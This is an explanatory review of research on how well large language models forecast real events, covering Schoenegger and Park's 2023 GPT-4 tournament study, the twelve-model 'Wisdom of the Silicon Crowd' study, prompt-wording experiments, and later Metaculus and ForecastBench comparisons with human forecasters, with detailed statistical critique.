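# The Schoenegger and Tetlock studies of forecasting by language models

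## GPT-4 in a 2023 forecasting tournament

Between 2023 and 2025, Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics and a changing group of coauthors published three studies of how well large language models predict real events. These models, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learn from text and answer written questions. In the first study, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a public forecasting tournament and compared its probabilities with those of the human entrants. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled the forecasts of twelve models and compared them with those of a human crowd. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested whether people forecast better with a model as an assistant.

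All three studies build on psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, but he did not become a coauthor until 2024. Schoenegger's only coauthor in 2023 was Peter Park of MIT, and the two thank Tetlock for comments.

### Tournaments, crowds and scores

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Metaculus, the platform that hosted GPT-4's tournament, lets anyone take part, build a track record and compete for prizes. In his research on earlier tournaments, Tetlock identified people who repeatedly made unusually accurate forecasts, and he called them superforecasters. They habitually start from the base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past. Some researchers now include this kind of advice in the prompts (written instructions) they give to models.

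The model's forecasts are usually compared with the crowd median, the middle value of all human forecasts on a question. The median is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel, so it is often more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it, even when the forecasters share some biases. A model can be less accurate than the median and still more accurate than many of the people in the crowd.

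Schoenegger and Park chose a forecasting tournament because its questions were about future events, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training text. Models had done well on bar exams and medical licensing exams, but those questions, or similar ones, may have been in the training text. A correct exam answer could therefore come from either understanding or memorization.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not:

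B = (f − o)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Researchers average the scores over questions, and lower is better. The rule rewards honest forecasts. If events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, the forecasts average 0.16, and inflating them to 95% would worsen the average to about 0.18. Answering 50% to every question always earns 0.25, the benchmark for forecasting with no information.

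### What GPT-4 had to do

The tournament was Metaculus's Quarterly Cup, which ran from July to early October 2023. It had 51 questions, and 843 people entered at least one forecast. Schoenegger and Park analysed the 23 yes/no questions, because GPT-4 could not answer the other types without extra human input. These covered a wide range of subjects, including whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon, whether the United Auto Workers would strike, and whether anyone would revive the Black Sea grain deal. Two of the 23 were about who would lead Gabon on 30 September, with a different candidate named in each. A forecaster who got one right would probably get the other right too, so the sample is effectively slightly smaller than 23 questions.

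For each question, the researchers opened a new chat in GPT-4's ordinary web interface. They first told the model "you are a superforecaster that has a strong track record" and asked it to weigh reasons on both sides, consider base rates and look at the question from different perspectives. Then they pasted in Metaculus's background text, the criteria for deciding the outcome and the question itself. GPT-4 replied with a probability and a short rationale. When it gave a range, they took the midpoint.

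GPT-4 made one forecast per question and did not revise it. People on Metaculus update their forecasts as news arrives, so using their final forecasts would have given them an advantage. Letting GPT-4 update too would have required someone to decide when to prompt it again and with what information. Schoenegger and Park instead recorded the human median at the end of the day GPT-4 made its forecast, when typically 37 people had forecast. This is the best feature of the design, because it removes most of the advantage of later updating.

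Schoenegger and Park leave it unclear which prompts gave GPT-4 the human median forecast. Metaculus displayed the median on some questions at the time of the forecast and not on others, and they write that "in the case of the latter" they included it in the prompt. Read literally, this means they supplied the median for the questions where it was unavailable, but they presumably meant the questions where it was displayed.

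### The result

GPT-4's Brier score averaged 0.20, and the crowd median's averaged 0.07. A forecaster scores 0.20 on a single question by assigning about 55% probability to the actual outcome, and 0.07 by assigning about 74%. Schoenegger and Park preregistered this comparison in a public plan before seeing the data, and the difference is statistically significant (p = .003). The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. It was on the correct side of 50% on 22 of them, compared with 16 for GPT-4.

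GPT-4's average score of 0.20 was not statistically distinguishable from 0.25 (p = .23), and Schoenegger and Park conclude that the model "did not even outperform a no-information baseline". This conclusion is less certain than the finding that GPT-4 did worse than the crowd, which is well established. GPT-4's scores varied a great deal across the 23 questions, and a rough 95% interval for its average runs from 0.12 to 0.28. That range is consistent with no forecasting ability or with a modest but real one.

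Schoenegger and Park also combined GPT-4 with the crowd in an exploratory analysis, weighting GPT-4 at 0.467 and the crowd at 0.533, and obtained a score of 0.13. However, their formula averages the two Brier scores, so the result must fall between them. Averaging the forecasts first and then scoring the result can do better than either GPT-4 or the crowd alone. The 0.13 is therefore little evidence of whether GPT-4 could have helped the crowd.

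GPT-4's 2023 score no longer reflects how well language models can forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the ten best forecasting bots (programs that use models to forecast without human help) trailed a team of professional forecasters by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The reasons GPT-4 failed in 2023 are of more lasting interest than its score.

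### Did GPT-4 hug the midpoint?

Schoenegger and Park tested whether caution explained GPT-4's results. OpenAI had tuned the model on human ratings of its answers, which might have pulled its probabilities towards 50%. That would move its Brier score towards 0.25 even if it had good information.

GPT-4's forecasts were less spread out than the crowd's, with a coefficient of variation (the spread relative to the mean) of 48% against 74%, which is consistent with caution. Schoenegger and Park dropped the idea that GPT-4 was cautious after a test found no significant difference in spread around the midpoint (p = .47). With 23 forecasts on each side, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so on its own it is weak evidence against caution.

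Some arithmetic on the published averages gives a stronger argument. Let d be the distance of a forecast from 50%, from 0 to 0.5. A forecast on the correct side of 50% has a Brier score of (0.5 − d)², or 0.25 − d + d², and one on the wrong side has a score of 0.25 + d + d². The average Brier score is therefore 0.25, plus the average of d², minus the average movement from 50% towards the truth, with movement the wrong way counted as negative.

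GPT-4's forecasts typically lay a little over 20 percentage points from the midpoint, which makes the average of d² about 0.05. A score of 0.20 then implies an average movement towards the truth of about 0.10. Now suppose somebody had stretched every forecast away from 50% by a factor k. The score would have been roughly

0.25 + 0.05k² − 0.10k

and this is lowest at k = 1. So bolder forecasts of the same kind would not have helped. The crowd's average movement towards the truth, by the same reckoning, was about 0.27. GPT-4 left the midpoint by a reasonable distance and too often went the wrong way, which looks like a shortage of information or judgement more than an excess of caution.

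### Old information and no search

GPT-4's training text stopped at a fixed date, and it could not search for later information, while people on Metaculus could read that morning's news. The background text reduced this disadvantage, but it included only what a Metaculus user or staff member had thought to write down. For the question of whether the House would vote before October on removing its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, the text included a journalist's claim on 19 September to have found a draft of the motion in a Capitol bathroom.

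Later evidence makes this explanation very plausible. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of its own analyses and outside research, cites a live test of one forecasting system in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as bad. It also cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models retrieved articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. These figures come from other systems and other questions, so their sizes don't carry over to GPT-4's score of 0.20, but they show fairly clearly that models forecast worse without recent information.

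The prompts for some questions included the human median, a good summary of current information, so GPT-4 could have matched the crowd on those questions by repeating the number. Schoenegger and Park found no significant difference between questions with and without the median (p = .085), and they infer that GPT-4 fell short of the crowd because of something in the model itself. The evidence for this is weak, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold, there were only 23 questions, and the description of which prompts included the median is garbled.

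### Would a better prompt have helped?

A prompt worded differently from the superforecaster prompt might have drawn better forecasts from the same model. Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and a fourth researcher later studied the effect of prompt wording in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes/no questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and resolved in December 2024, after all four models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of the other 37 added or changed one thing, and the researchers compared its Brier score with the control's on the same question and model.

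| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.001 |
| Earn a tip for a perfect forecast | +0.006 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Write five candidate answers, then pick the best | +0.033 |

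In the main preregistered analysis, only the prompts in the last two rows differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The published z-ratios suggest that the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons twice. With a single correction, the best prompt's effect is still not significant (p = .128). A simpler preregistered test, which ignores the similarity between forecasts on the same question, gave more favorable results for the prompts about base rates and similar cases. Even if it is real, the largest gain in the table is about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd in 2023.

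The harm from the Bayesian prompt surprised the researchers, who suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying reasoning. Overconfidence may explain some of the harm, since forecasts made with that prompt were an average of 19.9 points from the midpoint, compared with 13.4 for the control. It cannot explain all of the harm, because forecasts made with step-by-step reasoning were 17.2 points from the midpoint and were not harmed.

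Schoenegger and colleagues ran a follow-up on the same questions with 18 longer prompts and two added reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering. The prompts included combinations of the most successful earlier prompts, some generated by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and a long superforecaster persona adapted from the twelve-model study. The persona changed the Brier score by −0.002. Only one prompt, written by superforecasters, had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the forecasts less accurate.

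So the opening line of the 2023 prompt probably made little difference. But the experiment was limited because the models were given the questions without any news. One question was whether a weather station in the Auvergne would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. Without a weather report, a forecast near 50% is close to the best available, however the prompt is worded.

Metaculus's experiments fill this gap, because its bots read news summaries before forecasting. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, described a program that evolves prompts. The program drafted 25 prompts, tried them on 112 questions, altered and combined the best five, and repeated the process until it had tested 100 prompts. The finalists were then tested on 230 new questions. The scoring treated the Metaculus community's probability as the true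 one. Always answering 50% would score 0, and matching the community exactly would score 38.8.

The gains depended on the model. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small, weak model, the better of the two optimised prompts raised the score from −6.4 to 11.7. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.0 to 21.5, but the error bars overlapped. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with both of its optimised prompts than with the standard one.

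Metaculus reports that in a live test, the autumn 2025 tournament, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the standard one, over about 350 questions. The program may have learnt to match the community forecast instead of predicting events, though Metaculus lists several other possible causes. But when Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots the next season, in spring 2026, GPT-4.1 with the optimised prompt came seventh, ahead of several newer models, although its error bars included the scores of most bots ranked near it.

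Changing the model has had larger and steadier effects than changing the prompt. In late 2024 Metaculus ran four bots that differed only in their model. On a scale where 0 is the average of the competing bots, the bot with o1-preview scored 6.6 and the one with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −9.9. The best-known exception came in early 2025, when a hobbyist's bot built on GPT-4o and its smaller version finished 8th, while Metaculus's plain GPT-4o bot finished 44th. Metaculus still concluded from that tournament that the model matters more than the prompt. Better instructions might have improved GPT-4's score of 0.20 somewhat in 2023, but it is very unlikely that they would have brought it near 0.07.

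### One forecaster against many

The remaining explanation is that the contest was uneven, since on a typical question GPT-4 gave one forecast and the crowd median drew on 37. Schoenegger and Park did not report how GPT-4 compared with individual entrants, so their result doesn't show whether it was worse than an ordinary participant or only worse than the crowd median.

They offer the counterargument that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may already reflect the judgement of a crowd. This seems weak, because varied training text does not make a single answer the average of many independent judgements, and a second chat on the same question might well have produced a different number. They proposed a test that would gather forecasts from many models, with different training data and prompts, and compare them with the human crowd's.

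## Twelve models against a human crowd

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, ran the test that Schoenegger and Park had proposed. They released a preprint in February 2024, and *Science Advances* published the final version in November. Study 1, the first of the paper's two studies, compares the models with a human crowd and is the basis for the subtitle's claim that models "rival human crowd accuracy".

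The researchers used 31 yes/no questions from another Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The subjects ranged from the price of Bitcoin to whether at least four of nine large European cities would have a white Christmas. Forecasters, including one of the paper's authors, wrote the questions, and Metaculus staff reviewed them. Six questions concerned Israel or the war in Gaza, two the Red Sea and two the air in Delhi, so the set provides somewhat less independent evidence than 31 unrelated questions would.

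The twelve models came from companies in six countries and ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to much smaller systems. Three could search the internet. The researchers put each question to each model three times within 48 hours of the question opening, using public web interfaces and a superforecaster prompt much like the one from 2023. This should have produced 1,116 forecasts, but they obtained 1,007 because some interfaces failed, some models refused sensitive questions, and Google replaced the model behind its chatbot Bard partway through. The researchers used the median of the models' forecasts on each question as the ensemble's forecast.

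For the human forecast, the researchers recorded the Metaculus median at the end of the day the models answered, or at the end of the second day if the models answered on a question's first day. The tournament had 925 human forecasters, but that counts everyone who made at least one forecast on any question. The median on a single question in its first days almost certainly came from far fewer people, as it had in the 2023 tournament.

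As in 2023, the models made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have leaked to them. Leaks are very hard to rule out in studies that test models on questions already resolved.

### What the scores can support

The ensemble's Brier score averaged 0.20 and the human crowd's averaged 0.19, a difference that was not significant (p = .85). The ensemble was significantly more accurate than the no-information benchmark of 0.25 (p = .026, or .039 after a correction for multiple tests). GPT-4 had failed to beat that benchmark clearly in 2023. Schoenegger and colleagues had preregistered both of the ensemble's comparisons.

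A p-value of .85 means that the data show no sign of a difference, but a study with few questions can miss a large one. The published averages and spreads show how large. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 for the ensemble and 0.19 for the crowd, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(0.12²/31 + 0.19²/31) ≈ 0.04

Before rounding, the crowd was ahead by about 0.008. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −0.07 to +0.09, where positive numbers mean that the ensemble was worse. At the extremes, the ensemble could be much more accurate than the crowd, or it could trail the crowd by more than the 0.05 by which it beat someone who answers 50% to everything.

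The ensemble matched a human crowd that was not clearly better than guessing on these questions. Comparing the crowd's scores with 0.25, as the researchers did for the ensemble, gives a p-value of about .10. The crowd's average score was slightly better than the ensemble's, but its scores varied more, which suggests that it made bolder forecasts and scored badly when they were wrong.

The interval may be wider than necessary. The researchers used a t-test for two separate samples, although both crowds had answered the same 31 questions. A paired test would use the difference between the two scores on each question. If the same questions were hard for both crowds, taking the difference would remove some of the variation caused by difficulty and make the estimate more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, for example, the interval would shrink to about −0.05 to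 +0.07, which is still too wide to establish that the two crowds were equally accurate.

### The dispute over equivalence

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an exploratory equivalence test, which supports the claim that two things are nearly the same only if the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin in either direction. They chose a margin of 0.081, and the data ruled out larger differences in both directions (p = .017 and p = .040).

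The margin came from a convention in psychology that half a standard deviation is a "medium" effect. The scores had a pooled standard deviation of about 0.16, so the margin was about 0.08. This is a poor way to choose a margin for forecasting, because the margin widens when scores vary more between questions, regardless of how much accuracy a user of the forecasts would be willing to lose.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, criticised the test in September 2024, in a post about four papers that claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting. The company declared a conflict of interest, since much of its work would be obsolete if simple prompts could produce superhuman forecasts. It mainly objects that the margin is far too wide. By that standard, someone who knew every answer in advance would be equivalent to someone who gave about 72% to everything that happened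 and 28% to everything that did not. The pooled forecasts of superforecasters (0.146) would also count as equivalent to those of all participants on the public site Good Judgment Open (0.195).

This objection is right. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), another of the four papers, by Danny Halawi and colleagues, treats a difference of only 0.02 as large. Their system, which searched for news, scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch considers this difference of 0.03 a substantial shortfall, yet it is well within a margin of 0.081.

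FutureSearch also argues that the margin contradicts the paper's own finding that the ensemble beat 50% answers, because a crowd scoring 0.19 would count as equivalent to a forecaster scoring 0.25. This is less convincing, because a difference can be significantly greater than zero and still be smaller than the margin, so both findings can be true. FutureSearch also treats any two scores less than 0.081 apart as equivalent, whereas the test requires enough data to rule out a larger gap. With 31 questions, the human crowd's lead of about 0.06 over constant 50% answers would not have met that requirement. The width of the margin still matters because the same lead would have met it with many more questions and the same averages.

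A narrower margin would have required a much larger study. If the two crowds were equally accurate and their scores varied as much as they did here, an unpaired test would need about 170 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05. It would need more than a thousand for a margin of 0.02.

FutureSearch also criticized the study because nine of the twelve models had no internet access and the other three answered a single fixed prompt. When the company used this prompt to ask ChatGPT whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year, the model did not check whether they already had. These limits are a good reason to doubt that the ensemble would match a well-informed crowd on other questions, but they do not change the scores on these 31.

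The published paper is the closest thing to a reply. In their July 2024 preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues had already called the bounds "quite wide". They had also thanked two people outside the team for helping to find and correct a coding error in the equivalence test, but did not explain what the error had changed. *Science Advances* accepted *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* on 7 October, a few weeks after the critique. In the published version, the team dropped the equivalence result from the abstract, wrote that they could not identify "a narrow null effect", and added a section on the small number of questions. They also changed their description of the models from "on par with the human crowd" to "statistically indistinguishable". Either FutureSearch's critique or the journal's reviewers may have prompted these changes.

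The title kept the word "rival", and Tetlock went further in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, where he said that "AI predictions aren't just matching human expertise". Study 1 cannot support that claim about expertise, because its human benchmark was a median taken early in a tournament open to anyone.

### Why the human score changed

In 2023 GPT-4 alone had scored 0.20, the same as the ensemble of twelve. The human crowd's score worsened from 0.07 to 0.19, which accounts for most of the apparent progress towards parity. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that change, since a rough 95% interval around the crowd's 0.19 runs from 0.12 to 0.26, which excludes 0.07.

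The questions were different, and Brier scores depend heavily on the questions. A forecaster who knows that an event has a 95% chance of happening can expect a score of about 0.05, but one who knows that an event has a 50% chance can expect no better than 0.25. An equally skilled crowd would therefore have scored worse if more of the later questions were about events with a roughly 50% chance of happening.

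Harder questions should have hurt the models too, however. GPT-4 by itself scored 0.15 on the new set, compared with 0.20 in 2023. Chance could explain the gap, and the procedure also differed slightly, so this is weak evidence against the idea that the new questions were simply harder for everyone.

Newly opened questions may have been harder for people in particular, because people's main advantage was access to the news, and there may have been little relevant news yet. A median from the first day or two also reflects fewer forecasts and less research than a later one. On 15 of the 31 questions, forecasters could not yet see the crowd's forecast and adjust their own. Schoenegger and colleagues noted in the preprint that the later human medians they used in Study 2 were more accurate.

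The 0.19 therefore understates how accurate the crowd later became. The early comparison was fair to the models, which had to answer at the same time, but it is little evidence of whether they could match a crowd that had followed a question for weeks. Early medians also explain only part of the change since 2023. Schoenegger and Park had also matched the dates of the human and model forecasts, so timing helps explain the change only if their comparisons came later in the life of each question.

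### Professionals against bots

Later comparisons used more questions and stronger human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models' Brier scores "ostensibly surpass the human crowd", but a group of expert forecasters was significantly more accurate than the models.

Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026 it gave ten professionals 99 of the 297 questions in its bot tournament and hid their forecasts from the bots. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions. Choosing them on separate questions avoided favoring bots that were merely lucky on the questions used for the comparison. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

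The teams' head-to-head score is based on the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. On a yes/no question it is

100 × (ln p_bots − ln p_professionals)

Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. An average of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. The summer interval is approximated from the p-value of .935 that Wilson reports.

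| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals in the first four tournaments, but they had nearly closed the gap by spring 2026. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, for the same reason that Study 1 could not establish equality. These results are still more informative than Study 1's, because both 2026 intervals exclude a deficit as large as any of the four earlier averages. The bots very likely did catch up a great deal.

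In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, although the bots' wins were often larger. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot that season, but only four did in summer. The bot team's spring score was −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions, the type used in Study 1, and +3.47 on the 21 numeric questions. These samples are too small to show that the type of question made the difference.

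### Parity with superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about a different group, superforecasters. Tetlock co-founded the institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

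The institute called several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were .41 for Cassi, .16 and .15 for two entries from xAI, and .14 for one from Google DeepMind. As in Study 1, these values show only that the tests did not detect a difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The newest systems answered different questions, so the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with the superforecasters, and it acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

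Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to the age of the baseline. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them, and that teams have outperformed individuals in earlier research. ForecastBench may therefore show that AI systems match superforecasters working under those conditions, but not superforecasters at their best.

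Good Judgment also questions whether the systems are doing much forecasting of their own. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that repeats good market prices will be accurate but of little use on questions without a market. Good Judgment does not show that the leading systems in 2026 work this way, so its objection is a reason for further tests but not yet a refutation.

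Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that professionals had led in every quarterly competition "by a large margin", but Metaculus later published its 2026 results, which weakened that argument. Those results also avoid the problem of an old baseline, because the professionals and the bots answered the same questions in the same season.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that models could not compete with the best humans. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought they were close, but still described recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". That November, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) was less cautious, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting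 questions. The Metaculus results make rough equality plausible, but they don't show that the bots are better.

Alexander and Good Judgment both want AI tested on other kinds of question. Alexander wants to know how well it handles conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Good Judgment wants questions chosen by decision-makers, including some about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data.

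## What combining models adds

Schoenegger and colleagues attribute the ensemble's accuracy to pooling. In the preprint, they describe a "capabilities jump in moving from single frontier models to crowds of simple models". But GPT-4's score of 0.15 was better than the ensemble's 0.20. Pooling protected against the weakest models, but it was probably not why the ensemble kept up with the human crowd.

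### How errors cancel

Suppose that each of n forecasters misses the right probability by a random amount with variance s², and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one forecaster's error gives no clue to another's. If r is 1, they all err together. The sum of the errors has n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

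[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of forecasters grows. With twelve forecasts, the variance falls to 0.08s² if r is 0, but only to 0.54s² if r is 0.5. At r = 0.5, combining twelve forecasts reduces the variance slightly less than combining two independent ones, and even a thousand would not reduce it more than two independent ones.

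The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If everyone's forecasts are too high by the same amount b, this adds b² to the expected squared error, no matter how many forecasts are averaged.

This math applies to the mean, but the study used the median. A median is less sensitive to a few extreme forecasts, but it cannot remove an error that most of the forecasts share. Several of the twelve models were also closely related. The study used GPT-4 with and without Bing search, and Google's PaLM 2 both directly and through Bard. Solar-0-70B is a variation of Llama-2-70B.

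Averaging can improve forecasts even when their errors aren't independent. If two people give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean forecast of 70% gets a better score of 0.09. The Brier score of a mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, and the gain equals the variance of the forecasts around their mean. A median usually helps in the same way, but this isn't guaranteed. An ensemble's better score than its typical member is therefore weak evidence that the members' errors were independent.

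### The twelve scores

The preprint reports an accuracy score and a calibration index for each model. To compute the index, the researchers grouped forecasts by probability, compared the average forecast in each group with the share of that group's events that happened, and averaged the squared gaps. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
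| GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | 0.19 | 0.071 |
| Falcon-180B | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Coral | 0.38 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble median | 0.20 | 0.041 |

The twelve models average 0.23, so the ensemble was about 0.03 better than its average member. Coral, Cohere's model, accounts for about half of that gain, since the other eleven average 0.21. These averages are slightly imprecise because some models did not answer every question.

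Only three models beat the median, which Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably consider typical of the wisdom of crowds. But GPT-4 alone also scored better than the human crowd, which scored 0.19. GPT-4 beat the no-information benchmark of 0.25 by about five standard errors, while the ensemble beat it by a little over two. Studying GPT-4 alone would have led to much the same conclusions about these questions.

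### Picking the best model in advance

Someone choosing a model in October 2023 could not have seen this table. GPT-4 was an obvious candidate, though its poor result in the 2023 tournament was a reason to doubt it. The researchers chose GPT-4 and Claude 2 as the two frontier models for the paper's second study, but Claude 2 scored 0.21, so anyone who preferred it would have done slightly worse than the ensemble.

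The best of twelve scores is usually partly due to luck. GPT-4's lead over the ensemble was less than two standard errors by an unpaired calculation, so GPT-4 may not have been the better forecaster. In the second study, which used a longer prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.17 and Claude 2 scored 0.22 before the models received any human forecasts. GPT-4 therefore led Claude 2 with both prompts, but the questions were the same, so any luck in their outcomes would have affected both comparisons.

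An overall test found that accuracy differed among the twelve models and the human crowd (p = .002), but every significant pairwise difference involved Coral. Thirteen forecasters make 78 pairs, and the researchers corrected for that many comparisons. Judging by the published spreads, two forecasters had to differ by about 0.16 to be significantly different. GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70B was only 0.10. Coral's erratic scores also raised the threshold for every pair, because the test uses a pooled measure of spread.

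The test was therefore too weak to rank the other models or to show whether internet access helped. The three models with access came second, third and last.

A track record might help in choosing among models, but only if they had not already seen the answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) ranked 15 models on 208 resolved questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He then compared this ranking with one based on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, about half of which were also in the first set. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

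Douven attributes much of the reshuffling to contamination, meaning some models had learned the outcomes during training. In support of this explanation, models were more accurate on questions that resolved before their own training data ended. With only 94 questions, chance must have changed some models' ranks too. Either way, a ranking based on old questions is a poor guide to which model will forecast best.

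### The lean towards yes

The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues call this acquiescence bias, after the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked. They tested whether the average forecast was above 50%, and it clearly was. But forecasts should match how often events happen, which need not be half the time.

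The models may well have favoured yes, but the outcomes of these 31 questions aren't enough to establish it. If the average forecast of 57% was right, about 18 of the events should have happened, and 14 did. Chance alone would produce 14 or fewer a little more than one time in ten, and more often if related questions tended to resolve the same way.

If the 12-point gap was a real bias, it worsened the ensemble's Brier score by about 0.12², or 0.015, which is almost twice the human crowd's lead over the ensemble. The effect would have been larger on typical Metaculus questions, about 70% of which resolve no, according to Metaculus. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

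There is little reason to expect the median to counteract a bias that most models share. If most models are 12 points too high, the middle forecast will be too high as well. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the median "is able to counteract even this acquiescence bias", but the median of all 1,007 forecasts was 60%, higher than the mean, so there is no sign that taking the middle value reduced the bias. In the preprint, they also describe the ensemble as overconfident, meaning that its probabilities were too high. The ensemble did reasonably well despite this bias.

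The best evidence for their claim is the calibration index. The ensemble's 0.041 was better than that of every model except Falcon-180B. But good calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who gave 45% to every question in this set would have been almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any event from any other. The Brier score can be split approximately into

calibration index − resolution + q(1 − q)

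where resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and q is the share that happen. Here q(1 − q) is about 0.25, which implies a resolution of about 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.09 for the ensemble. Pooling seems to have improved calibration while diluting GPT-4's better judgement about which events would happen. With 31 questions spread over several groups, both parts of the split are noisy, so this is only suggestive.

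### How similar are different models' errors?

Most direct measurements of shared errors come from tests with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Combining the best models may therefore cancel less error than one would expect from models made by different companies.

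In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The researchers attribute the vote's shortfall to correlated errors. The vote also weighted the weakest and strongest models equally, which probably lowered its accuracy too.

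Neither agreement rate can be used as r in the formula, because two models that guess wrongly will sometimes pick the same option by chance, and because a multiple-choice answer is not a probability. Forecasting also has a source of shared error that exams lack. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who correctly gave it 10% scores badly. Still, the results make an r near 0 very unlikely.

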